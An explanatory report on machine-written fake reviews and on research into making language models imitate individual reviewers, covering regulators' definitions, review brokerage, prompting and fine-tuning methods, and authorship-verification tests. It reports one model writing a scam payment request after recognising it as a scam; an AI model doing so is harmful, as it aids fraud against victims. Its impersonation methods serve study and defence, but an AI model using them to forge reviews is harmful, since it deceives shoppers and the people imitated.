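# Machine-written fake reviews and the imitation of individual reviewers

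## What counts as a fake review, and what changes when a machine can write as a particular person?

Online reviews are the star ratings and comments that customers post about products, shops, restaurants, hotels, doctors and tradespeople. They appear on marketplaces such as Amazon, on Google Maps, and on review sites such as Yelp and Trustpilot. Shoppers who can't handle a product before buying it have few other ways to learn from people who already own one. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers. Because consumers rely on reviews, good ratings are worth money to businesses, and some businesses buy them.

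A fake review is a review that does not reflect a real experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, uses nearly the same definition in *Fake reviews* (2025): a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". A fake review can be positive, to promote a seller, or negative, to damage a rival. A review is not fake just because the business dislikes it. The reviewer also does not need to have paid. The CMA accepts as genuine a review of a gift that a friend bought, or of a hotel stay that the guest cut short because the place felt unsafe.

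The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, distinguishes three kinds of fake review in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). A review can mislead readers about whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience with it was.

The two regulators differ a little over insincere praise, though the difference doesn't affect most of the cases that matter. According to FTC staff, the American rule does not cover a customer who claims to like a product but doesn't, because the rule concerns what happened, not opinions. The CMA's examples of fake reviews include one that says a product met expectations when it did not. So a customer who used a mediocre vacuum cleaner and called it everything they had hoped for has probably written a fake review under the British guidance,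 but perhaps not under the American rule.

### Real or fake, human or machine

A machine-written review, meaning one whose text a language model produced, is fake only if it isn't based on real experience. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, and it produces text by making that prediction repeatedly. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. The text that a user gives the model to work from is called the prompt. "Write a five-star review of a garden hose" is a complete prompt, and the person who types it may have used the hose even though the model has not.

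The two questions give four combinations. The hotel guest who leaves early and writes a complaint that evening has had a real experience and described it unaided. The whole system depends on ordinary reviews like this one.

In an AI-assisted review, the customer describes a real experience but uses a model to draft or polish the text. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that some non-native English speakers use AI tools to get the language of their reviews right. Amazon and Trustpilot told reporters that they would allow such reviews if the experience was genuine, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own copy.

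A person can also write a fake review without any help. BuzzFeed News described a paid reviewer, Jake, who did not own an iPhone. He took an iPhone case out of its box, photographed it, praised its sleek design and volume buttons, and gave it five stars without ever trying it.

The remaining combination has neither an experience nor a human author. The FTC brought a complaint against Rytr, whose writing tool had a feature for producing reviews. According to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum Fake Reviews Edition*, the FTC alleged that a user could enter as little as a product's name and get back a detailed review with specifics unrelated to anything the user had typed.

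Anyone who treats "machine-written" as another word for "fake" will therefore accuse the non-native speaker and acquit Jake. The categories do overlap at one point, though, because an AI-assisted review stays genuine only if the customer checks the details. Suppose a customer who owns a blender types only its name into such a tool and posts whatever comes back. The experience is real, but the review may describe a quiet motor or a prompt delivery that the customer never had, which makes it false in the third of the FTC's senses.

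### How sellers bought reviews before language models

Businesses were paying for reviews before language models existed. Osborne uses the term "review brokerage" for the trade in which a business pays a third party for reviews that inflate its rating. Some sellers recruit reviewers through social networks, especially Facebook, and offer free products or a commission in exchange for five-star reviews. Others order reviews from specialised websites that coordinate individuals or bots (automated accounts). In October 2024, Amazon and Google filed parallel lawsuits against one such site, Bigboostup.com, which according to Amazon (2024) sold fake reviews of products on Amazon and businesses on Google.

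Sellers' agents usually recruit Amazon reviewers by advertising in Facebook groups or writing to people directly. The reviewer chooses an item, buys it with their own money, and gets a refund only after posting a glowing five-star review. When the British consumer organisation Which? contacted agents for *How Facebook fuels Amazon's fake reviews* (2022), several opened with an identical message offering free products in five countries and a full refund after the review. Which? inferred that the agents shared a boss or that one person was running several profiles. Rajvardhan Oak, a PhD student, saw the same kind of offer in a Facebook advertisement for a free robot vacuum cleaner. Oak did not want to risk $300 and waited for something cheaper, a $20 neck pillow, according to UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews*.

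Sellers use this roundabout arrangement because a real order earns the review a "verified purchase" mark, which shows that the platform has a record of the purchase. Some also tell the reviewer to search for the product by keyword, since a direct link might expose the scheme.

Some reviews from this market are not fake in the strict sense. If a buyer uses the neck pillow, likes it and says so without disclosing the payment, the experience is real, and the CMA treats the review as a separate offence, a "concealed incentivised review". The review is fake if the buyer never took the pillow out of its bag. The CMA lists buy-first, refund-later schemes under a heading that covers both kinds, which seems sensible because a buyer who must give five stars to get a refund can't easily give an honest three.

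Osborne writes for an advocacy group critical of large platforms, but the account of the trade matches what Which? and Oak found first-hand. Osborne argues that honest sellers who lose business to bought ratings, and find no recourse, are tempted to buy ratings themselves. Brokers adapt as detection improves, and Osborne thinks campaigns to educate shoppers do little good. Osborne would put the burden on the companies instead. Platforms that host reviews would impose harsher penalties, and the social networks where brokers recruit would ban search terms more strictly and check advertisers more carefully. Osborne also calls for experiments with other ways of rating products, and asks whether platforms have a financial interest in letting the problem persist. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining that last question with regard to Amazon and has made no finding.

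A language model can remove the cost of writing a fake review, but writing was a small part of what Jake was paid for. He got a $10 refund for the phone case and $3, potentially more, for his trouble. Those few dollars covered the photograph, the writing and the use of an established account. A model cannot supply the purchase behind the verified mark, and fake reviews still need accounts that look as if real people own them, or a way to pay real people for the use of theirs. Software agents can fill in sign-up forms, but phone numbers, payment cards and delivered goods still cost money.

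The saving is proportionally larger for reviews that need no purchase. Anyone with a Google account can rate a plumber or a dentist, so the accounts and the text make up most of the expense of faking these reviews. For two hundred of them, a fraudster used to have to pay writers or recycle phrases, which are easy to spot when repeated. A model writes a new text each time. When the FTC issued its rule, it was worried that bad actors could now produce large numbers of realistic fakes "quickly and cheaply" and spread them across several platforms.

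### Three ways to use the text

The crudest use is flooding, or posting many machine-written fake reviews under invented or bought accounts. Flooding needs a large supply of accounts and enough variety in wording that the reviews don't resemble one another. The supposed authors don't need to be convincing as people, because each may post only once. The main target is the average rating and review count at the top of the page, along with the ranking that platforms derive from them, so shoppers who read no reviews are deceived just as much as those who do. A person can also flood a product page by hand. The FTC gives the example of a business that employs one real consumer to write fifty reviews of a product under different names.

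Inventing a reviewer with a consistent voice and a history takes more patience. The fraudster keeps one account going for months and gives it a home town, a taste in food, a few verbal habits and a run of unremarkable reviews before using it to praise a paying client. A model can help keep the persona consistent if each prompt includes a description of it and its earlier posts. This deceives the more careful readers, who click on a name to see who wrote the review, and also the platform, to the extent that it trusts accounts with a long record.

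Yelp's "Elite" badge gives people a reason to build up a history of reviews. Yelp intends the badge to show users that they can trust a reviewer's content. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-generated posts on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to publish enough reviews to earn it. Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who founded the watchdog Fake Review Watch, said that fraudsters want the badge because it makes their profiles look more realistic. Spero sells detection software and was inferring motives from the outside, and some of the people seeking the badge may be real diners padding their records with AI-generated reviews.

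Impersonation means writing text meant to pass as the work of a specific real person. A fraudster can break into the person's account or set up a new profile with their name and photograph. A hijacked account comes with its followers, badges and purchase record, but anyone can compare the forged review with the owner's genuine ones. A copied profile has no such history, and imitating the person's voice matters only to readers who already know it. In both cases the fraudster needs samples of the person's writing, which reviewers publish openly. The readers most at risk are those who follow that person and act on their reviews. The person imitated is also wronged, since they appear to vouch for something they may never have seen.

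*Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* (Foran, 2026) describes a crude case of impersonation in Toronto. Someone had posted Google reviews of a local window company under the names of Tom Hanks, Bruce Springsteen, Madonna and Lauren Bacall, who died in 2014. The company said that it had never authorised or knowingly engaged anyone to post fake reviews, and Google took them down. The reviews gave readers no reason to believe that the celebrities had written them. A more careful forger would imitate the style of a reviewer whom a few thousand people in one city trust about restaurants.

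Before language models, that last step took a skilled mimic. Now a forger can try prompting with examples or fine-tuning. Prompting with examples means putting the person's past texts into the model's input and asking for a new one in the same style. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Neither technique is dishonest in itself. If critics have a model draft reviews in their own style, about meals they ate, they are producing AI-assisted reviews.

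The CMA uses "review hijacking" to mean attaching one product's reviews to a different product, so that a new kettle is listed with an old toaster's star ratings. The term usually does not refer to stolen accounts.

### What software can be asked to judge

Two kinds of program examine the text of a review. A detector tests whether a machine wrote it. Authorship verification tests whether two texts have the same author, which is more useful when a trusted reviewer suddenly sounds odd. Neither establishes whether the reviewer ate the meal, so even a perfect detector would flag the non-native speaker and pass Jake.

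Detectors also make mistakes, and the harm those mistakes do depends on two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of human-written reviews that a detector wrongly flags as machine-written. The base rate is the share of all reviews that are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written reviews, has a false positive rate of 2%, and checks 10,000 reviews. If the base rate is 5%, it catches 450 of the 500 machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so about 70% of its flags are right. If the base rate is 0.5%, it catches 45 of the 50 machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 human-written ones, so only about 18% of its flags are right.

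## How is a model made to write in one reviewer's voice?

Most people who build software to write in a particular customer's style don't intend to deceive anyone. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, and a suggestion is more persuasive when it comes with a reason. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Review-LLM* that many customers leave a star rating but no text. A model might supply the missing text. In *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting*, Kusano (2025), who works at the technology company NEC, hopes to reduce what businesses spend on surveys and interviews by predicting what customers would say. Li and Tuzhilin (2019), in *Towards Controllable and Personalized Review Generation*, had a writing aid in mind, since few buyers take the time to write reviews and more might do so with better tools.

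Much of this research relies on the same experiment. Researchers hide a customer's most recent review and give a model the earlier ones, along with some facts about the product. The model writes a review, and the researchers measure how closely it resembles the hidden one. A model that does well on this test as a writing aid could therefore also be useful to a forger. The forger's task is easier than a recommender system's, because the system has to guess whether the customer liked the product, while the forger has already decided what the review will say and only has to imitate the customer's voice.

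### What the overlap scores measure

The most common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Suppose a customer wrote "The kettle boils fast but the lid sticks" and a model produces "The kettle boils quickly but the lid leaks". The two share six of their eight words in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose the model produces "Boils fast. Lid sticks, though." This version gets the complaint right, unlike the first, but it shares only four words in order, which are 80% of its own text (P) and 50% of the customer's (R). ROUGE-L combines the two fractions as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to about 0.62.

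BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "fast" and "quickly" get similar lists. The program then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities.

Kusano measured these scores without any imitation by comparing the real reviews of 1,600 Amazon customers with other people's reviews of the same products. A randomly chosen review by another person averaged 0.12 on ROUGE-L and 0.845 on BERTScore. The closest match among the other reviewers, who typically numbered about 60, averaged 0.226 and 0.873. No imitation method in Kusano's main test averaged above 0.164 on ROUGE-L. The closest match has an advantage because picking it requires the real review, but a text can evidently score well without any attempt at the customer's voice.

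An experiment in *PeReGrINE* (Au and Lin, 2026) supports the same point. A small model wrote reviews of beauty products from different source material. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap, was 0.110 when the model had only the product description, 0.114 when it had only the customer's past reviews, and 0.123 when it had both plus other people's reviews of the product. A second measure tracked how far each text strayed from the customer's usual style, sentiment, length and ratings, with lower scores being better. Past reviews alone scored best at 0.199, compared with 0.251 for all the sources together and 0.274 for the product description. Adding the other sources to the past reviews therefore increased overlap but lost most of the gain in likeness to the customer. Au and Lin describe the second measure as a heuristic, but the disagreement between the two measures is large enough to matter.

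In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had models imitate 50 bloggers and scored the results in several ways, including authorship verification and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L's correlation with the other measures was never above 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model can also raise its similarity to a reviewer by copying phrases from that person's old reviews, as the strongest imitator did in Gupta and Ishihara's *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026).

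Someone who follows a reviewer judges a forgery by what they remember of the person, without a hidden original to compare it with, so a single lapse can expose it. If a forged review had a vegetarian critic praising the steak, neither score would change much. Low scores don't show that a forgery is unconvincing either, since a reviewer who wrote about the same kettle twice, a month apart, would probably not match their own wording very well.

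### From word counts to prompts

Li and Tuzhilin's RevGAN came out three years before ChatGPT. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces text, a second tries to distinguish it from real text, and each improves by competing with the other. RevGAN's second network accepted only real reviews with the requested sentiment, positive or negative, which pushed the first to match that sentiment.

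RevGAN represented a customer's voice by how often they had used each word in past reviews. It multiplied the model's probability for each possible next word by that frequency, so words the customer used often became more likely to appear. One customer had praised the "comfortable feel" of some guitar picks, and RevGAN repeated the phrase in a new review: "you would really love that comfortable feel from it!"

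Li and Tuzhilin trained and tested the system on 44,006 Amazon reviews by 3,697 people, covering musical instruments, car accessories and garden products. The system scored 44.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L with the word counts and 41.3 without them. Later systems score far lower, but papers use different products, reference texts and ways of computing the score, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

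They also sent out 100 questionnaires that mixed real and generated reviews, and 36 people replied. The respondents judged 119 of the 180 real reviews to be human, along with 118 of the 180 that RevGAN personalised with the word counts and 102 of the 180 it produced without them. They were asked only whether a person had written each review, not whether a particular person had.

The obvious way to make a large language model imitate a reviewer is to include examples of that person's reviews in the prompt, but this works less well than one might expect. Kusano gave a small OpenAI model five of a customer's past reviews in a single prompt. The generated reviews averaged 0.133 on ROUGE-L and 0.848 on BERTScore, hardly better than a randomly chosen review by someone else. Using ten past reviews made little difference.

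Much longer histories did not greatly improve the scores. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models the histories of Amazon customers with at least 50 past interactions, and in some categories at least 1,000. The models' ROUGE-L scores were between 0.10 and 0.18. GPT-5 scored below the smaller GPT-5-Mini in three of four product categories. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures show what plain prompting achieved and are not an upper limit.

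Researchers therefore try to select the most useful past reviews. One way is to search a customer's history for reviews relevant to the new product and put only those in the prompt. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Amazon book reviews, where ROUGE-L rose from 0.146 with no personal information to 0.164. Au and Lin's system instead selects the reviews most typical of the customer's style, whatever the product, based on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the use of "I". In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the benefit of condensing or selecting the history depended on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet's score on books rose from 0.110 to as much as 0.144, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 0.16.

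Au and Lin point out that a search using words from the hidden review may lead the model towards the answer, which is a weakness in some of these experiments. Qiu and colleagues' search includes the hidden review's title, which in one of their examples is "A little too epic", for an *Aquaman* disc. The title gives a recommender system an advantage it would not have in practice, but a forger would have the title because forgers write it themselves.

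### Fine-tuning across many reviewers

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8b, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, on 5,000 examples from five Amazon categories. Each example listed the products a customer had bought, with the customer's review and star rating for each, followed by a new product and the customer's rating of it. The model learned to produce the customer's actual review of the new product. Each customer had between 10 and 30 past purchases.

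The ratings were meant to correct what Peng and colleagues call the "polite" phenomenon. Language models tend to be agreeable, so they may write a kind review for a customer who hated the product. Kusano also got few negative reviews from plain prompting, and one version of Au and Lin's system gave five stars in 85 of 100 cases, compared with 54 for the real customers.

On ordinary reviews, the fine-tuned model reached a ROUGE-L of 26.9 out of 100. GPT-4o, which had the same information but no extra training, got 8.5. Peng and colleagues then ran a harder test that consisted only of negative reviews. Their model fell to 16.6, still ahead of GPT-4o at 9.9, and without the star ratings it managed only 13.5. So the ratings did help with complaints. On a measure of similarity in meaning, however, the two models were practically level on the negative reviews, at 39.4 and 39.2. (Peng and colleagues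 call this measure BertScore too, but it compares whole texts instead of pairing words, so its values are not on Kusano's scale.)

The fine-tuned model may have scored higher than GPT-4o partly because its reviews were shorter. ROUGE-L penalises unmatched words, so any model that learns to be brief will score better on it. Amazon reviews are often a sentence or two, but GPT-4o wrote long paragraphs. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a customer complained that the parts of a jewellery kit did not match. The fine-tuned model made the complaint briefly, while GPT-4o began by declaring extreme disappointment and then wrote at length about the finish of the components.

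The model trained on thousands of customers, and its only information about the individual was the history in the prompt. Its reviews may sound like this customer, or merely like an Amazon customer. Peng and colleagues don't report swapping in somebody else's history to see whether the score fell, which would have helped to separate the two. The ten PhD students they hired to compare generated reviews with real ones judged whether the meaning was similar and were not asked about authorship. A model that merely sounds like an ordinary customer would be of little use for impersonation, though it would suit flooding very well.

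### What sets one reviewer apart

Qiu and colleagues argue that a person's style is how they differ from other people, and that a model can't find those differences by reading only that person's reviews. Their method, Difference-aware Personalization Learning, uses up to eight of a customer's past reviews and other people's reviews of the same products. It groups the other reviewers by similarity and picks a typical member from each of four groups. A language model then describes how the customer differs from these four in writing style, emotional tone and the way they convey meaning. A summary of the differences goes into the prompt for the new review. The method doesn't use fine-tuning.

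The gains were small but consistent across books, films and music. On books, ROUGE-L reached 0.172, compared with 0.164 for selecting relevant past reviews, 0.161 for summarising them and 0.167 for the best rival method. Choosing the four comparison customers at random worked almost as well as choosing them carefully.

Qiu and colleagues split customers into two halves by how far their past writing lay from the average. Compared with using no personal information, their method improved scores more for the unusual half. A distinctive voice might give a model more to copy, or the gain might be larger because a generic review is presumably a worse match for an unusual customer to begin with. The larger gain doesn't mean that the final match was closer. In their ethics statement, they warn that someone could use such detailed profiles for surveillance or targeted manipulation, but they don't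 mention using them to write as the customer.

Kusano's conversational prompting is for imitating people who have written very few reviews. It gives the model a customer's past reviews unchanged, but as a conversation rather than a list. In this conversation, the model appears to have written the reviews itself, and the customer approves of them. A second version adds reviews by other people, which the customer rejects as nothing like their own.

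With five past reviews, the first version averaged 0.154 on ROUGE-L and 0.857 on BERTScore, compared with 0.133 and 0.848 for the plain list. The version with rejected reviews reached 0.161 to 0.164 on ROUGE-L, depending on where those reviews came from. Two past reviews were enough to exceed 0.14. The conversational format beat the plain list on all five models Kusano tried, and it produced a more realistic share of complaints.

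One customer, for example, writes music reviews of two or three short, warm sentences about how good a singer's voice is. For a Moody Blues collection, the plain prompt produced a long paragraph that listed hit songs and praised the booklet. The conversational prompts produced three short sentences about the band's "unique sound", a phrase also in the real review. The second imitation is clearly better, but much of the improvement comes from matching the short length of the customer's reviews.

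Kusano also ranked each generated review among the strangers' reviews by its closeness to the real one. Reviews from plain prompting ranked no higher than a random stranger's review, while those from conversational prompting did. This ranking also uses BERTScore, so it adds little independent evidence that the generated reviews matched the reviewer's voice.

### A competition to simulate reviewers

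*AgentSociety Challenge* (Yan, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an international contest held in early 2025, in which 295 teams made more than 1,400 submissions over 37 days. In one of its two tracks, teams built agents, programs in which a language model looks up information and works through a task in steps. Each agent was given a real user of Yelp, Amazon or Goodreads and an item, and had to produce the star rating and review that the user would have written. It could search the user's history and other people's reviews, but not the user's real rating and review of that item.

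The organisers scored each predicted star rating by its distance from the true one. For the text, they gave half the weight to topic and a quarter each to sentiment and emotional tone. Style had no score of its own, although the topic measure may have picked up a little of it. An agent could score well by predicting that a user would be mildly annoyed about slow service, even if its review used words the user would never choose.

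The three best agents worked in much the same way, retrieving past reviews, planning and then writing, and their special features suited the contest's scoring. The ASC team adjusted its predicted stars using the average ratings of the user and the item. The JiuWen team broke reviews down into aspects such as service and product features. JiuWen was a joint team from Renmin University and Huawei and took second place, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC Team Wins Silver Medal at WWW 2025 AgentSociety Challenge* (2025).

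Performance improved by 21.9% during the first phase and by 9.1% in the final, which admitted only the top 20 teams. The first figure needs some care, because agents built by the organisers wrote the "true" reviews in that phase. In the final, 60% of the answers came from real people. Yan and colleagues defend the mixture by showing that agents that did well on simulated answers also did well on real ones, with a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the simulated answers ranked the agents sensibly, but it concerns opinions and tone, and is little help in judging whether an agent could pass for the user.

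### The argument that impersonation is now cheap

Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that small, freely available models and efficient fine-tuning have made it practical to impersonate specific people at scale from small amounts of public text. Most research on personalisation does not draw this conclusion. Their main concern is fraudulent email, but the argument applies to anyone who has published enough writing.

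A model can be made to write in one reviewer's voice by fine-tuning it on that person's texts, which is different from what Peng and colleagues did. Fine-tuning takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200, or it can be done for free on a cloud service. Running the finished model takes even less time. Iofinova and colleagues timed a model of the right size on a $2,500 laptop, and it needed about 20 seconds to write a 200-word email.

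The evidence on quality comes from an earlier email-writing system called Panza. Models trained on about 75 of a person's emails scored about as well on word overlap as models trained on hundreds. In a test with human readers, more than half of the emails from the 75-email models passed as genuine, even though the readers had reason to be suspicious. Iofinova and colleagues used the same technique on two people from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails, and got the models to write confessions of theft and requests for money in each person's style.

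The cost figures are convincing, but it is less certain how well the quality carries over to reviews, because Panza's evidence comes from emails. The customers in Au and Lin's test sets had written six to ten earlier reviews on average, far fewer than 75. Prolific reviewers have that much text online, and they are also the ones with followers worth deceiving. Sawant, who tested only prompting, suspects that closely matching an author will require fine-tuning, which would support Iofinova and colleagues' decision to worry about it.

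Iofinova and colleagues consider the objection that personalisation may add little to the existing danger of fraud. They concede that nobody has yet measured how much it adds, but they think the threat is credible enough to act on, and they point out that the person imitated is a second victim. Another objection is that digital signatures could prove who sent a message. They welcome signatures but note that few people use them, and that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could sign a forgery anyway. A hijacked review account poses the same problem, since the platform would see the right person's login. They also respond to the objection that managing such risks isn't a scientist's job, arguing that researchers are well placed to foresee them.

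Iofinova and colleagues also sent four requests for potentially harmful messages, such as a plea for an urgent loan through an unfamiliar website, to five models of the time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed meaningful safeguards. It recognised the loan request as a scam, but then wrote a version that asked for a bank transfer instead. The researchers want developers to train models to refuse more of these requests. Such training would probably do little to prevent fake reviews, because a request to review a restaurant in the style of some attached samples looks the same whether it comes from the critic who wrote them or from a forger.

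Some developers already require people to register before downloading an open model, but modified copies circulate without that condition. Iofinova and colleagues also propose that sites hosting models use automatic similarity checks to apply the original controls to every modified copy. They suggest altering the parameters of each downloaded copy very slightly, so that an unauthorised copy could be traced to its source. They admit that nobody can restrict access to models that are already public.

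Iofinova and colleagues also ask for better measurement. They regard the standard scores as a poor guide to the quality of personalised text, which also makes it hard to estimate how much of someone's writing a forger needs. Until researchers can estimate that, a reviewer with 30 published reviews can't know whether those are enough for a forger to imitate them.

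## How closely do the imitations match the person?

Word-overlap scores compare a forged review with one real review, so they are of little use in measuring whether the forgery sounds like the person. Forensic linguists, who analyse disputed texts for courts, use a more direct test, authorship verification, to judge whether two texts have the same author. A forgery that passes has reproduced something that recurs across the person's writing. Researchers have also shown imitations to the writer's friends and relatives, and some models did better with these readers than most models have done against verification software.

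### How authorship verification works

Older verification methods count specific patterns, such as short strings of characters that appear in both texts or arrangements of small words like "of" and "but". Many newer ones use a neural network that converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers whose meanings nobody chooses in advance. Developers train the network on texts by many people, adjusting its parameters until two texts by one person produce similar vectors and texts by different people produce dissimilar ones.

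The software then compares two vectors by the angle between them. For vectors a and b, the cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but two per text are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one review becomes (3, 4) and a second (4, 3). Multiplying and adding gives 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. A third review, (5, 0), is at a distance of 1 − 15/25, or 0.40, from the first. A review that became (6, 8) would be at distance zero from the first, because the two vectors point in the same direction and their lengths don't affect the distance.

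Someone then has to choose a threshold, the distance below which the software treats two texts as the work of one author. Gupta and Ishihara chose theirs using two reviews from each of 2,144 Amazon reviewers. They compared these same-author pairs with an equal number of pairs written by two different people. Of the six networks they tried, a version of LUAR did best. Its average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. When one pair of each kind is picked at random, the same-author pair is closer about 96% of the time.

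Suppose a forged review is at a distance of 0.30 from the victim's real ones. The software rejects it because 0.30 is above the threshold of 0.265. The forgery is about 0.10 further away than one person's reviews typically are from each other, and 0.07 closer than a stranger's review typically is. This puts it about 40% of the way from a typical stranger's review to the victim's own. A distance of 0.30 does not mean that the texts match by 70%, or that there is a 30% chance of forgery. Raising the threshold to 0.32 would let this review through, but more reviews by strangers would pass too.

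### A test on 100 Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then used this threshold to test how well six models could imitate individual reviewers. They chose the 100 people whose reviews were most consistent in style. The distance between two reviews by the same person in this group averaged 0.131, compared with the usual 0.197, and every such pair fell below the threshold. A real review by one of these people should therefore pass.

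Each prompt contained three of a person's past reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words. The product had to come from a category the examples did not cover, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the person's opinions about, say, headphones. Gupta and Ishihara wrote a simple prompt, of the kind a forger with no expertise might use, and a more detailed one that listed aspects of style to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two sets of examples per person and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews, for a total of 2,400. The researchers left out Perplexity because it repeatedly refused the task.

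The table shows the share of reviews that passed as the target's own work and the number of sentences each model copied exactly from the examples.

| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Passed, overall | Sentences copied, simple prompt | Sentences copied, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
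| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Only Gemini fooled the software regularly, and even its average distance from the target was 0.30, as in the example above. Claude averaged 0.377, and the other four models were above 0.44 with either prompt. Reviews by randomly chosen strangers average 0.371, so the imitations by five of the six models were, on average, further from the customer's writing than a stranger's reviews were. A stranger's review is at least written the way people write reviews on Amazon. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that a model may need to learn the conventions of a genre as well as the habits of the individual, and their prompts included little about the genre.

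### Imitating by copying

Most of Gemini's lead appears to come from copying. It wrote 200 reviews for each prompt, so 743 copied sentences works out to between three and four per review. People also repeat themselves, but much less. Gupta and Ishihara split each reviewer's six real reviews into two sets of three, compared the sets, and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 people.

They also looked for sentences that a model had copied with small changes. To score each pair of sentences, they divided the number of three-word sequences the two share by the number of distinct sequences in both combined. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of their ten distinct sequences, so the score is 0.5. In another case, Gemini kept a long complaint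 almost word for word but replaced the brand name, Proctor-Silex, with "off-brand torture device".

For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara took the highest score that any sentence reached. These scores averaged over 0.90 for Gemini and less than 0.30 for every other model. The average between the two sets of a person's own reviews was 0.33. Telling Gemini not to copy made hardly any difference.

A forger might not mind copied sentences if the review passes as genuine. But a platform that keeps all of a customer's old reviews can search them for repeated sentences far more easily than it can analyse style, and a loyal follower might remember the joke about the torture device. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that a similar style is not enough to show good imitation unless somebody also checks for copying.

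Reviewers reuse favourite phrases, and most models reused fewer of them than the reviewers did. An instruction not to repeat phrases may therefore cause a model to leave out part of the person's voice. Grok's results are consistent with this explanation. With the detailed prompt, its exact copies fell from 38 to 2, its few successes disappeared, and its average distance rose from 0.447 to 0.532. But the detailed prompt differed in other ways too, so the ban on copying may not be the cause.

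### Which reviewers are easiest to imitate

All the models except DeepSeek came significantly closer to reviewers who wrote more consistently. The correlation between the spread of a person's reviews and the distance of the imitations was 0.66 for Gemini, about 0.5 for Claude, and around 0.4 for Grok and the two OpenAI models. Some of this could be because a forged review can't be close to all three examples if the examples are far from one another. The effect is still notable because the researchers had picked these people for their consistency, so they differed little in this respect to begin with.

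In Gupta and Ishihara's results, having an unusual style made no reliable difference to how hard a reviewer was to imitate, even though Qiu and colleagues' method had raised overlap scores most for customers who wrote unusually. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that a reviewer who wants to be hard to imitate would do better to vary their style than to adopt an unusual one.

Because the chosen reviewers were so consistent, these success rates seem close to the best case for this kind of prompting, at least with these models. The choice also makes the verification software look more accurate than it would be on a real site. Some real customers write a careful essay one week and a grumpy note the next, and the software would treat some of their genuine reviews as someone else's work.

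The reviews were also very long, whereas many Amazon reviews are only a sentence or two. Short reviews give verification software much less text to analyze and a forger fewer chances to make a mistake, so the 97.5% failure rate over 700 words might not hold for them. Newer models have since replaced all six that Gupta and Ishihara tested in December 2025 and January 2026.

### Emails, blogs and tweets

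Other researchers have found similar weaknesses with different people and software. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, blogs and Reddit posts. Each prompt contained five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person. The model had to expand the summary into a full text, which verification software then compared with the original.

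The results depended heavily on the kind of writing. The software attributed 95% to 97% of the imitation news articles and about 96% of the emails to the author being imitated, but only 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts. Product reviews are probably more like Reddit and blog posts, because they are informal and have little fixed structure.

Even the high scores are weaker evidence of imitation than they look. When Wang and colleagues gave four of the models only the summary, without samples of the person's writing, news articles still passed 93% to 94% of the time and emails about 85%. The summary included the subject, which can be enough to recognise a journalist who covers one industry. Adding the five samples raised the pass rate by only about 3 percentage points for news and 11 for email. On blogs, the pass rate was 8% to 10% without the samples and roughly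 doubled with them.

Varying the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. In a smaller follow-up test, choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered the pass rate from 68% to 53% for Reddit posts and from 19% to 10% for blogs. Wang and colleagues think these narrower samples show the model too little of how the person's writing varies. Searching for relevant past reviews raised the overlap scores in Qiu and colleagues' work, so a technique that helps a model match the expected words may make its style less like the writer's.

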